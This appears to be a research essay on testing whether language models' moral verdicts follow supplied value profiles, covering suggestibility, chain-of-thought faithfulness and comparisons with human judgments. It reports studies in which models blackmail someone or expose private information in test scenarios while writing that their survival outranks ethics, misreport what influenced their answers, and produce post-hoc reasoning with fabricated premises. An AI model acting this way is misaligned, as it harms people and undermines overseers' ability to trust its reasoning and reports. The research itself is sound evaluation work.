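The *DailyDilemmas* results are the most relevant to profiles because the cues promoted a value without naming an option. The models had to work out which action served that value, as they do with DMP, and their choices almost never moved significantly in the wrong direction. This is encouraging, although each cue promoted only one value.

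The drift looks tiny compared with the 10-point difference expected between two runs of 32 calls. On the rescue task, this is largely because each rate combines hundreds of answers, many of them to easy comparisons that came out the same way every time. These figures can't be applied to a study with a few dozen calls per dilemma, which needs its own measurement of drift.

Testing cues in both directions catches errors that testing one direction would miss. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young over the old in 57% of cases. This rose to 90% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also rose, to 70%, when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. Both effects persisted across ten rewordings of the cue, including one in capitals and one with typing errors. If only the cue in favour of the young had been tested, GPT-5.2 would have appeared to follow the user's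 preference.

Even when the model had no clear preference at baseline, one of the two cues worked significantly better than the other in about 40% of such conditions on the first two tasks. Value profiles could show the same imbalance, so an autonomy profile might change the verdict even if a loyalty profile doesn't.

### Asking the model what influenced it

A model may wrongly deny that the profile changed its verdict, though asking it would take much less work than testing. Blandfort and colleagues tried asking GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. After a choice, they asked whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it and, if so, whether it had worked. They examined 5,200 answers from conditions in which the cue had significantly shifted choices the wrong way. In 78% of them, the model correctly named the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

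This figure mainly reflects GPT-5.2, which gave 5,100 of the 5,200 answers. DeepSeek gave the other 100, and 92% of those instead acknowledged the effect.

Many of the denials may also have been correct. The researchers used the overall rate in a condition to identify the shift, then counted every sampled answer from that condition. If a cue moves a rate by 20 points, about one answer in five is different because of it. The other four would have been the same anyway, so "it did not affect my choice" is true for them. The 78% therefore doesn't show how often the models' self-reports were wrong.

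A model's reports about what influenced its answers can't replace the experiment. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported an effect in 79% of answers from conditions where the cue had worked as intended, but in only 25% where it had backfired. If reports about value profiles are equally uneven, they will make profiles look more reliable than they are. The reverse error is also likely with DMP. Because its prompt tells the model to judge by the profile, the model may attribute a verdict to the profile that it would have given anyway.

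### Why one flip rate misleads

Huang and Zhang show that a single flip rate, the simplest summary of such tests, leaves out how a model's response varies with the kind of objection. Their main experiment used 240 short moral stories and several kinds of objection. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the matched control. When the user mildly questioned the answer without stating an opinion, the difference was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the question had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the opinion. Across ten models, the rankings for the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so the models had no single level of resistance that a flip rate could measure.

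The choice of dilemmas matters just as much. The researchers first asked each model for a verdict on every story 21 times. Objections had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's verdicts were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. A stated opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 26 points on average, but by 92 points on the ten stories where it was least settled. A dataset with more such stories would make the same model look far more changeable.

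For value profiles, this means reporting effects separately for dilemmas where the baseline is firm and those where it is divided. Leaving out the firm dilemmas would be a mistake, because they were numerous enough to still supply about half of the total effect in the most easily moved models. Following a profile is also hardest on these dilemmas, and rationalisation is most likely.

The wording of the question can also flip a verdict. In yes-or-no versions, objections made some models more likely to answer "no", both when asked if the act was wrong and when asked if it was acceptable. The largest shift was 26 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since "no" clears the narrator in one version and condemns the narrator in the other, asking only one version would make a preference for the word "no" look like a moral judgment. DMP uses the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so half the calls should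 list them in the opposite order, and a further check should ask the question both ways.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to a dilemma, such as a different day or one irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, and third-person versions changed the most verdicts, at 27.3%. A profile effect that appears in only one version of a story is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on the profile. The baseline may move between versions, but the difference between loyalty and autonomy profiles should remain.

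Finally, a flip rate counts good and bad changes together. Huang and Zhang repeated their experiment with arithmetic, where every answer is right or wrong. When faced with a confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, usually after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but the verdict that a profile favours can serve as one. Changes towards that verdict should be reported separately from changes away from it.

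### Responding to values or to any suggestion

A model could pass several of these tests because almost any change to the prompt can change its verdict. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's stories, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models judged that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," which added no facts about what had happened. Three of the models now blamed him.

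Across all stories, cues of this sort changed 10.8% of verdicts, not much more than repetition did. The direction of the changes was more informative. A remark that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points, and self-defence by the narrator raised it by 1.9 points. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because other people's opinions and a narrator's attitude can be evidence. A test of suggestibility therefore needs cues that contain no reasons.

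Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without explaining why. Half of these cues pointed towards the benchmark's correct answer and half pointed away from it. Kim and Flanigan divided the rate of helpful changes by the rate of harmful ones. The ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. They interpret the moral result as a failure by the models to distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

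The moral result may have a simpler explanation. Before any cue, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If those answers had no relation to the models' own judgments, "towards the correct answer" was an arbitrary direction, and the ratio would be near 1 however the models reached their verdicts. The study is better evidence of how much models differ in suggestibility. Under strong cues, GPT-4o changed 13 to 15% of its moral answers, and GPT-4o-mini changed 62 to 68%. If DMP ran on a model like GPT-4o-mini, its verdicts could easily change a lot whatever the profiles contained.

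Unlike these cues, a value profile doesn't state a verdict, so the model has to work out what the values imply for the case. One way to test whether it does is to find a second dilemma in which the same values favour the opposite verdicts.

| What the narrator does | Loyalty profile favours | Autonomy profile favours |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay for the brother's degree | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
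| Pays, but only if the brother studies what the family has chosen | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

A model that applies the values should reverse its pattern between the two rows. A model that has merely linked the word "loyalty" with condemnation will be harsher with loyalty profiles in both. If a_1 and l_1 are the acceptance rates with autonomy and loyalty profiles in the first dilemma, and a_2 and l_2 are the rates in the second, the reversal is

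X = (a_1 − l_1) − (a_2 − l_2)

Model A accepted the first act in 88% of answers with autonomy profiles and 13% with loyalty profiles, a difference of 75 points. If its rates in the second dilemma were 20% and 80%, X would be 75 + 60 = 135 points, out of a possible 200. If it reacted only to the word, the difference would be 75 points in both dilemmas and X would be zero. General strictness also cancels out, because it affects both profiles in a dilemma equally.

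Another test adds a conflicting opinion to the prompt, without reasons to support it. The prompt contains a loyalty profile but says that most readers found the refusal to pay acceptable. DMP instructs the model to judge by the profile alone, so a model that follows the instruction should still mostly condemn the refusal. The test should also include the reverse case, where the prompt contains an autonomy profile but says that most readers condemned the refusal. If the verdict follows the readers in both cases, the model is suggestible, and its earlier agreement with the profiles is poor evidence that the values guided it.

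## Testing whether the written reasoning helps produce the verdict

A verdict can depend on the profile without depending on anything the model writes about the profile. DMP's printed rationale, for instance, comes after the verdict and so can't influence it.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can run to many paragraphs and can influence the verdict. Russo and colleagues tested ten models without profiles, including two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Their average verdict gaps were only one or two points smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, so reasoning first did little to reproduce human disagreement. Companies such as OpenAI usually show only summaries of the chain of thought, so experiments that edit it need open models.

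Researchers can also tell an ordinary model to give its reasons first, which changed many verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. But reasoning first may do more than give the model reasons to use. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it did so at only 23.2%, but it also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Reasoning first made the model stay silent more often, whether or not silence was correct. Comparing the two orders therefore can't show whether the content of the reasons mattered.

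### Direct and indirect paths

When the model writes its reasoning before its verdict, a profile can affect the verdict in two ways. On the direct path, the model responds to the profile itself, which is still in the prompt when it writes the verdict. On the indirect path, the profile changes the reasoning and the reasoning changes the verdict. Causal mediation analysis separates the paths by combining one profile with reasoning written under a different profile.

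Let R(p, r) be the share of "acceptable" verdicts when the prompt contains profile p and the reasoning comes from a run with profile r. For a loyalty profile (L) and an autonomy profile (A), the total effect splits into two parts:

R(A, A) − R(L, L) = [R(L, A) − R(L, L)] + [R(A, A) − R(L, A)]

The first bracket measures the indirect effect, since only the reasoning changes, and the second measures the direct effect, since only the profile changes. The table shows both effects for the refusal to pay for a brother's degree, with invented numbers for two models.

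| Profile in the prompt | Reasoning written under | Model C accepts | Model D accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Loyalty | 15% | 15% |
| Loyalty | Autonomy | 55% | 20% |
| Autonomy | Loyalty | 30% | 80% |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | 85% | 85% |

The total effect is 70 points in both models. In model C, 40 points come through the reasoning and 30 directly from the profile. In model D, only 5 points come through the reasoning, so the written reasoning has little effect on the verdict even though the profile changes it. Neither model is rationalising as defined here, because a rationalising model would have about the same rate in the first and last rows.

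The split between direct and indirect effects can depend on whether we change the profile or the reasoning first. If we change model C's profile first, the direct effect is 15 points and the indirect effect is 55. A study should report the results for both orders. For model C, the reasoning accounts for 40 to 55 of the 70 points, depending on the order.

A real swap test would go as follows:

1. Collect several chains of thought under each profile, because a single chain is only one of many the model might have written.
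2. Delete the closing sentences that state a verdict, since the model could simply copy them.
3. Delete any mention of the profile's scores. A chain that includes "my profile gives autonomy 0.7" would carry the profile along with the reasoning.
4. Insert each chain into both prompts, let the model finish, and record the verdicts.

With 20 chains per profile and 10 completions of each chain in each prompt, this takes 800 calls per dilemma. Other interventions take less compute or answer narrower questions.

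| Intervention | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons first | Whether writing reasons in advance changes verdicts | Whether the content or the format changed them |
| Cut the reasoning short | Whether the missing part mattered | Whether the interruption itself disturbed the model |
| Replace it with neutral filler | How much damage to the format matters | Whether the filler has an effect of its own |
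| Insert reasoning written under another profile | Whether the verdict follows the reasoning | Whether the model would have written such reasoning in this case |
| Keep the reasoning and remove the profile | Whether the reasoning can carry the effect alone | Whether the profile also acts directly |
| Predict the verdict from internal activity before any reasoning | Whether the verdict is already foreseeable | Whether the model uses that information |

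### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Two papers from 2023 shaped most later work. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al.) put misleading cues into prompts, such as example questions whose correct answer always had the same letter. Models followed the cues and justified their answers without mentioning the cues. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al.) cut the model's reasoning short, corrupted it or replaced it with dots, and counted the model as not needing its reasoning if the answer stayed the same.

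Turpin's design tests whether the written reasoning mentions a factor that influenced the model's answer, while Lanham's tests whether the reasoning itself influenced the answer. A chain of thought can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

Omissions remained common in later models. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a wrong option or one the model hadn't chosen. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. When the researchers replaced those chains with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. Reasoning that omits an influence can therefore still affect the answer, although the damaged format may have caused some of these changes.

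Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions are a matter of brevity. When they sampled 16 chains per question from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. That is a generous measure. If r is the chance that a single chain mentions the hint, the chance over 16 chains is

1 − (1 − r)^16

which reaches 90% when r is only 13%. Most individual chains could still be silent about the professor. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples hardly helped.

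With DMP, the opposite error is more likely. Family loyalty may appear in every paragraph of a chain of thought while the verdict depends on something else. Counting mentions can't detect this, and the model's own reports are unreliable, so the test has to alter the reasoning itself and check whether the verdict changes.

### Cutting the reasoning and replacing it

Mendi and Bent show that when cutting off a model's reasoning changes its decisions, this isn't strong evidence that the model relied on the missing part. Cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, but using neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Filler contains no argument, so much of the effect must come from disturbing the format. Without usable reasoning, the model defaulted to speaking almost every time, and nearly all the changes were in that direction.

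The researchers attribute the 12.6-point difference to the content of the first half, which the truncated version keeps. This explanation holds only if the filler replaced the whole chain. They say it did when they discuss the result, but when they describe the method, they say it replaced only the second half. In that case both versions contain the first half, and the difference shows only that replacing the second half with filler is more disruptive than leaving it out.

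Moral verdicts could have the same problem. If a model falls back on "acceptable" whenever its reasoning is damaged, researchers will find many changed verdicts on dilemmas where the intact reasoning had led to "unacceptable". They should therefore report the direction of the changes and compare the new verdicts with those the model gives without reasoning.

Reasoning about another question may be a better control than filler, because it looks like what the model normally writes. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced each chain of reasoning with five others of similar length from different questions. In every model tested, the original answer became less probable on average, so the models weren't using the reasoning merely as extra time to compute. For DMP, a chain written under the same profile about a different dilemma would keep the format and the talk of values,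 and remove only the application of those values to the case.

The importance of the written reasoning also depends on the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and inserted an error into one step of its reasoning. They then deleted everything after the error and had the model continue.

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
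|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model usually continued as if the error weren't there. Differences in the kinds of error between tasks don't explain the pattern, since numerical errors led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases when the arithmetic was harder. Jia and Mu also found that the wrong continuations reused more of the planted words than the correct ones did, which is evidence against the explanation that a model near the limit of its ability goes wrong after any disturbance.

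Accuracy can't be compared on moral dilemmas, but the consistency of a model's baseline verdict might similarly indicate how much its written reasoning affects the verdict. A model that accepts an act 99% of the time may do so despite a flawed argument in its reasoning, but the same argument may decide the verdict when the model is split. Nobody seems to have tested this with value profiles, so a swap test run only on dilemmas that split the model could overstate how much the reasoning matters on others.

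### Inserting an argument for the other side

The closest experiment on moral questions comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. For 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for each side. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for the same action or the other one.

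| Model | Choice changed after an argument for the same action | Choice changed after an argument for the other action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

The argument for the same action is a good control, because it shows that foreign text alone changed few choices. (The description of the experiment names a Qwen model where the results name GPT-5 mini, so the middle row may have the wrong label.)

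These very large effects make it hard to maintain that moral reasoning never influences the verdict. The benchmark's creators conclude that the models' reasoning is "likely faithful", which is more than the experiment shows. Each expert argued for a specific action, so a model could have followed the stated conclusion and ignored the argument. The test also covers only cases where the text opposes the model's choice. In ordinary use, a model might settle on a verdict first and write reasoning to match, so the two would never conflict.

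Small insertions, by contrast, can understate how much the reasoning affects the verdict. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which models could blackmail someone or expose private information. Adding a handwritten sentence of doubt or ethical concern to the reasoning hardly changed how often the models did so. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those that meant the same as the handwritten one. These had much larger effects, and some stopped the behavior entirely. The models often ignored or overwrote sentences that didn't fit the rest of their reasoning.

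If inserting different reasoning doesn't change the verdict, that is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter. For tests of value profiles, reasoning that the same model wrote under another profile is a better insert than an expert's essay or an edited sentence, though it may still clash with the profile in the prompt.

### Does a stated reason matter?

The same paper also tests whether a single stated reason affects the outcome. In the blackmail scenarios, models sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics, which looks like the motive for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning from that sentence onward, repeating this each time the idea came back. They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea.

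Removing the sentences about survival took one to four attempts and barely affected the rate of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. The researchers suggest that the talk of survival was mostly justification after the fact.

This method would suit DMP. Suppose a model with a loyalty profile writes "family should come first" and condemns the refusal to pay. A researcher could regenerate the reasoning from that sentence onward, keep only the versions that never return to family, and see whether the model still condemns the refusal. If it does so just as often, the sentence didn't contribute to the verdict. Other sentences or the profile itself might still have contributed, so researchers need to run the swap test as well.

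### Keeping the reasoning and removing the profile

Macar and colleagues also tested whether a hint can still influence the answer through the written reasoning after the hint is removed. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised that answer's probability by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

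The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

This supports an indirect path, but the evidence is exaggerated because all 40 chains were selected for having reached the hinted answer. Some might have leaned that way even without the hint. A nearly complete chain will also lead to its own conclusion in any prompt. Chains that reached the same answer with no hint would be a useful control.

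With DMP, the experimenter would keep the reasoning written under a loyalty profile, delete the profile and the instruction to follow it, and compare the acceptance rate with the baseline verdict. The procedure could use about a thirteenth as many model calls if it followed *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which cut its reasoning chains only every four sentences and sampled 30 answers at each point.

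Reasoning can also pass on influences that have nothing to do with values. Kim and Flanigan examined 250 chains of thought in which a model had followed a misleading cue on a moral question. In 81.6% of them, the cue had affected the reasoning itself. In only 16%, the model reasoned to one answer and then gave another, compared with 34.8% on factual questions. These labels assume that the benchmark's moral answers are right, which is doubtful because the models initially agreed with only half of them. Still, even when a chain of thought fits its verdict, a misleading cue may have shaped the reasoning from the start.

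### Looking for the verdict before the reasoning

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's final answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning. If the probe succeeds, the model's answer may already be fixed at that point.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found such early answers and showed that they influence the final ones, because shifting the activations along the probe's direction made models change their final answers. When the shift led to a wrong answer, the reasoning changed to fit it. Some chains included fabricated premises, some drew a conclusion that didn't follow from true ones, and many did both.

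Mendi and Bent found almost the reverse. They scored their probes by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted Qwen3-8B's decision to speak with a score of 0.66, barely above the 0.63 a classifier scored using only the words of the conversation. The probe's score was still below 0.7 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and jumped to 0.98 only at the end. By then the reasoning may have stated the decision, so the late probe could be detecting what the model had just written. For a version of the model trained to answer immediately, a probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything. Whether a model decides early seems to depend on its training and the task, so results from quizzes don't show whether it does so on moral dilemmas.

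In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason through moral problems in four steps and used another model to score how much each step drew on five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The dominant theory changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time, and fewer than 18% of reasoning chains kept the same one throughout. In two open models, probes predicted the mix of theories from the model's activations with 17 to 22% less error than a baseline that ignored the activations.

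However, these probes were applied at the end of each written step, so they may have detected the theory in the text the model had just written. They also predicted the theory rather than the verdict. When the researchers altered the activations to make the reasoning more consistent, the link between consistency and accuracy became stronger in one model and disappeared in the other. The study shows that the models contain information about ethical theories, but does not establish whether that information helps determine their verdicts.

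For value profiles, a more direct probe would keep the dilemma fixed, vary the profile, and predict the verdict from the end of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning. If the probe predicts that the model will accept the refusal under every profile, and the model still does so after reasoning about loyalty, that would be strong evidence of rationalisation. If the early prediction already varies with the profile, the profile is probably affecting the verdict through the direct path. However, the probe might only have learned to recognise the word "loyalty", so researchers should also test it on a dilemma where loyalty favours the opposite verdict.

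### Better arguments without better judgments

A model may give steady verdicts and good arguments even if the arguments don't help to produce the verdicts, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) suggest in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged best.

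| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to the order of the options but slightly more likely to accept a user's premises, and its judgments of fables got worse. The model scored its own answers for how far they accepted the user's premises, but rescoring the same answers with a larger model also showed an increase. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, so the exact figures could easily differ for other sizes or repeat runs.

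The training may also have weakened the connection between the model's private reasoning and its printed argument. Only the argument was rewarded, and it grew from 780 to 1,078 words while the reasoning shrank from 392 to 265. The vocabulary overlap between the two fell by 35%, whereas it rose by 4% when the reward also covered the reasoning. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure, and a short chain of thought can still determine a verdict. But if developers reward models for persuasive rationales, a DMP study could find that the rationales fit their profiles better and the verdicts vary less between runs, even if the reasoning contributes no more to the verdicts than before.

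## Checking the changed verdicts against real people

A model's verdict can depend on a value profile and still be wrong about the people who hold those values. Suppose half of the people judging the refusal to pay for a brother's degree cite family, and 30% of them accept the refusal. The other half cite autonomy, and 70% of them accept it, so 50% accept it overall. The table compares these people with three imaginary models that receive family and autonomy profiles in equal numbers.

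| | Accepts, family | Accepts, autonomy | Accepts, total | Verdict gap (points) | Average error within groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 70% | 50% | – | – |
| Model E | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| Model F | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| Model G | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 20 |

Model E has the two rates reversed, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example, so it is 40 points off in each group even though its verdict gap is zero. It would also score well on a test that measured only the size of the profile's effect, because its acceptance rate differs by 40 points between the two profiles, as people's does. Model F's acceptance rate doesn't change with the profile, and model G's changes in the right direction but by twice as much as people's.

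It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from the matching totals that any of these models judges as family-minded people do. An ecological fallacy is the error of inferring how individuals behave from figures for a whole group. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with real models. In earlier research by Bisbee and colleagues, the average answers of simulated survey respondents could match people's averages, but nearly half of the regression coefficients, which describe how answers vary with people's characteristics, differed significantly from those in human data. In a third of cases the sign was reversed.

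### Comparing verdicts value by value

The obvious check is to compare people who cite a value with the model's answers when it receives that value:

C = Σ_g s_g |h_g − m_g|

Here h_g is the acceptance rate among people who cite value g, m_g is the model's acceptance rate with the matching profile, and s_g is that group's share of all the people. For model E, C is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 points. If the model receives the profiles in the same proportions as people cite the values, C is at least as large as the verdict gap, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the verdict gap but not in C.

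C is 20 points for both model F and model G, so it can't distinguish them, and a study should also report the signed difference between the groups. Among people, acceptance is 40 points higher in the autonomy group than in the family group. The same difference is −40 points for model E, 0 for model F and 80 for model G.

Russo and colleagues already have the verdicts and value labels for this check, but each dilemma has only 32 comments. If comments cite three values on average, about five of the 32 will mention autonomy, the most common value. An acceptance rate based on five people can only be a multiple of 20%. Pooling 50 dilemmas would give about 250 comments that mention autonomy and a margin of error of roughly 6 points.

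Pooling the dilemmas can also mislead, because people cite autonomy more often in some than in others. If they mostly cite it where nearly everyone accepts the act, autonomy will appear to make people lenient even if it has no effect. The model should therefore be compared with the commenters separately for each dilemma. If 50% of all commenters accept an act and 70% of those who cite autonomy do, the model's acceptance rate with autonomy profiles should also be about 20 points above its average for that dilemma.

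### Values that already contain the verdict

Even a perfect match on this check could be misleading. A commenter who has already decided that the narrator is in the right might write "you don't owe anyone your savings", from which the extraction model would infer that the commenter values autonomy. A second model, given autonomy as a profile, then judges that the narrator was right to refuse. This model seems to have predicted the verdict from the commenter's values, but the commenter may have chosen that value to defend the verdict.

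A comment's verdict can usually be predicted from the rest of its text. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) removed the verdict tags from about 600,000 comments on the same forum and trained a classifier to recover the verdicts from the remaining text. It was right 86% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for always guessing the more common verdict. A classifier given the original post instead was right only 62% of the time, worse than always guessing that the narrator was cleared.

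A value label carries less information than a whole comment, which may include a sentence such as "that was cruel of you". Researchers could measure how well the labels alone predict the verdict, but this wouldn't show whether a value guided the verdict or was chosen afterwards to justify it, because both would predict it equally well.

DMP has a milder form of this problem. It pools values from the whole forum, so no individual's verdict reaches the prompt. But if commenters usually judge the narrator's behaviour acceptable, they will mention many values that excuse people, and the sampled profiles will lean towards "acceptable" before the model has read the case. The 300 new dilemmas can't rule this out because they come from the same forum. One test would be to count values separately in comments that accept the behaviour and comments that condemn it, then give the two counts equal weight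 when sampling profiles. If the verdict gap grew, the forum's leaning probably explained part of DMP's success.

### Asking about values separately

The cleanest solution is to measure people's values without reference to the dilemmas they will judge. In the questionnaire that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used, each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. The questionnaire doesn't mention the brother's tuition fees, so respondents can't choose answers to defend a verdict on that dilemma.

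Values measured this way are a weaker guide to particular judgments. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values people endorsed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with those expressed in their choices. People's reported priorities can also shift after brief interventions, or after they are merely asked to reflect on their values, according to evidence cited in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026).

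A good study would therefore leave some time between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, and ask for reasons only after collecting all the verdicts. A second group could judge the dilemmas first, to show whether answering the questionnaire changes the verdicts.

The language model should also be compared with a fair benchmark, since nobody could predict verdicts perfectly from such a questionnaire. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three language models predict 340 Americans' answers to two questions about vaccines from six personal characteristics, then fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same characteristics. The statistical model agreed with people's answers significantly better than the language models did in four of the six comparisons. Fitting a similar model to the questionnaire values would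 show how much of their predictive information a language model fails to use.

### Predicting one person's verdict

A stricter test is to give the model one person's profile and compare its prediction with that person's verdict. The profile can come from a questionnaire or, as in Sorensen and colleagues' work on prose profiles, from the person's judgments of other cases. Either way, the profile must not be based on the verdict being predicted.

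Accuracy alone is a poor measure here. If 90% of people condemn an act, predicting "unacceptable" for everyone is 90% accurate without using any information about individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with such a baseline, which predicted the average answer to each question for every participant. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

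The researchers then subtracted the average from both the predictions and the answers, leaving only how each person differed from it. The models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of that variation. In one dataset, a model explained 4.4%, which fell to almost zero when they randomly reassigned its predictions to other participants. The model had therefore used the personal descriptions, but they helped it predict only a small part of how people differed.

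People's inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall. In a dataset where participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation between individuals was stable. The questions came from surveys and experiments rather than moral dilemmas, so the figure for moral verdicts could be quite different. A study of value profiles should ask its participants to judge some dilemmas twice.

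Direct evidence comes from the forum that supplied DMP's data. *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) used GPT-4o to predict the verdicts of eight commenters, each of whom had judged at least 1,782 posts. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100, where a coin toss would score about 50.

| What GPT-4o received | All posts | Controversial posts |
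|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar posts | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The person's past choices between conflicting values | 78.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 on all posts when given comments by other people, so most of its score does not depend on information about the individual. The person's past choices between values added six points. On controversial posts, where the majority verdict had less than 70% support, they added eight, though the score was still low. The other kinds of personal information helped no more on controversial posts than on posts in general.

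How the profile described values also mattered. When the researchers sorted the comments into Schwartz's ten broad values instead, the score on controversial posts was only 55.0. One commenter put respect for boundaries ahead of social expectations in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted, and another did so in 45%. DMP's profiles don't record such choices. However, Lee and Goldwasser's sample is tiny, and people who judge thousands of strangers' quarrels may be unusually consistent.

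### Matching a crowd and predicting its members

The two kinds of test can favour different models. Suppose 70% of people accept an act and a model knows nothing about them as individuals. Its best prediction for each person is "acceptable", which is right 70% of the time but gives a verdict gap of 30 points. If it instead answers "acceptable" at random 70% of the time, the expected totals match, but it is right about individuals less often:

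0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) likewise notes that matching a distribution better can make individual predictions less accurate. Ahn and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one of their datasets. Training a model on people's answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then captured less than half as much about how particular people answered particular questions.

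Improvements in individual scores need the same scrutiny. When Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts in a formal style, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions agreed better with individuals' confidence in federal vaccine oversight but matched the overall distribution of answers less closely. The agreement score rose even though the average squared error was slightly larger, which is possible because the score also depends on how widely the predictions spread.

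### New topics and other communities

A model that passes these checks on one forum may have learned that forum's habits. Russo and colleagues' 300 extra dilemmas were new, but of the same kind as the originals. To test new topics, researchers could leave out every dilemma about money, estimate the value profiles from the rest, and then test the model on the money dilemmas.

Other communities are a harder problem because people can cite the same value but apply it differently. Suppose 30% of people who cite family accept the brother's refusal in one country, but only 10% do in another. A model given the same family profile and dilemma for both countries will produce about the same acceptance rate for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. It would need information about what family duties involve in each country, as well as how much people care about family.

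Results should also be reported separately for each group within a community. On a five-point question about vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions in Huang and Lee's study were off by an average of 0.60 points for Democrats and 1.62 for Republicans. A single average would have hidden that difference. Prompting with value profiles could also be less accurate for some groups, especially people whose outlook is rare in the model's training data.

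### Matching verdicts, different reasons

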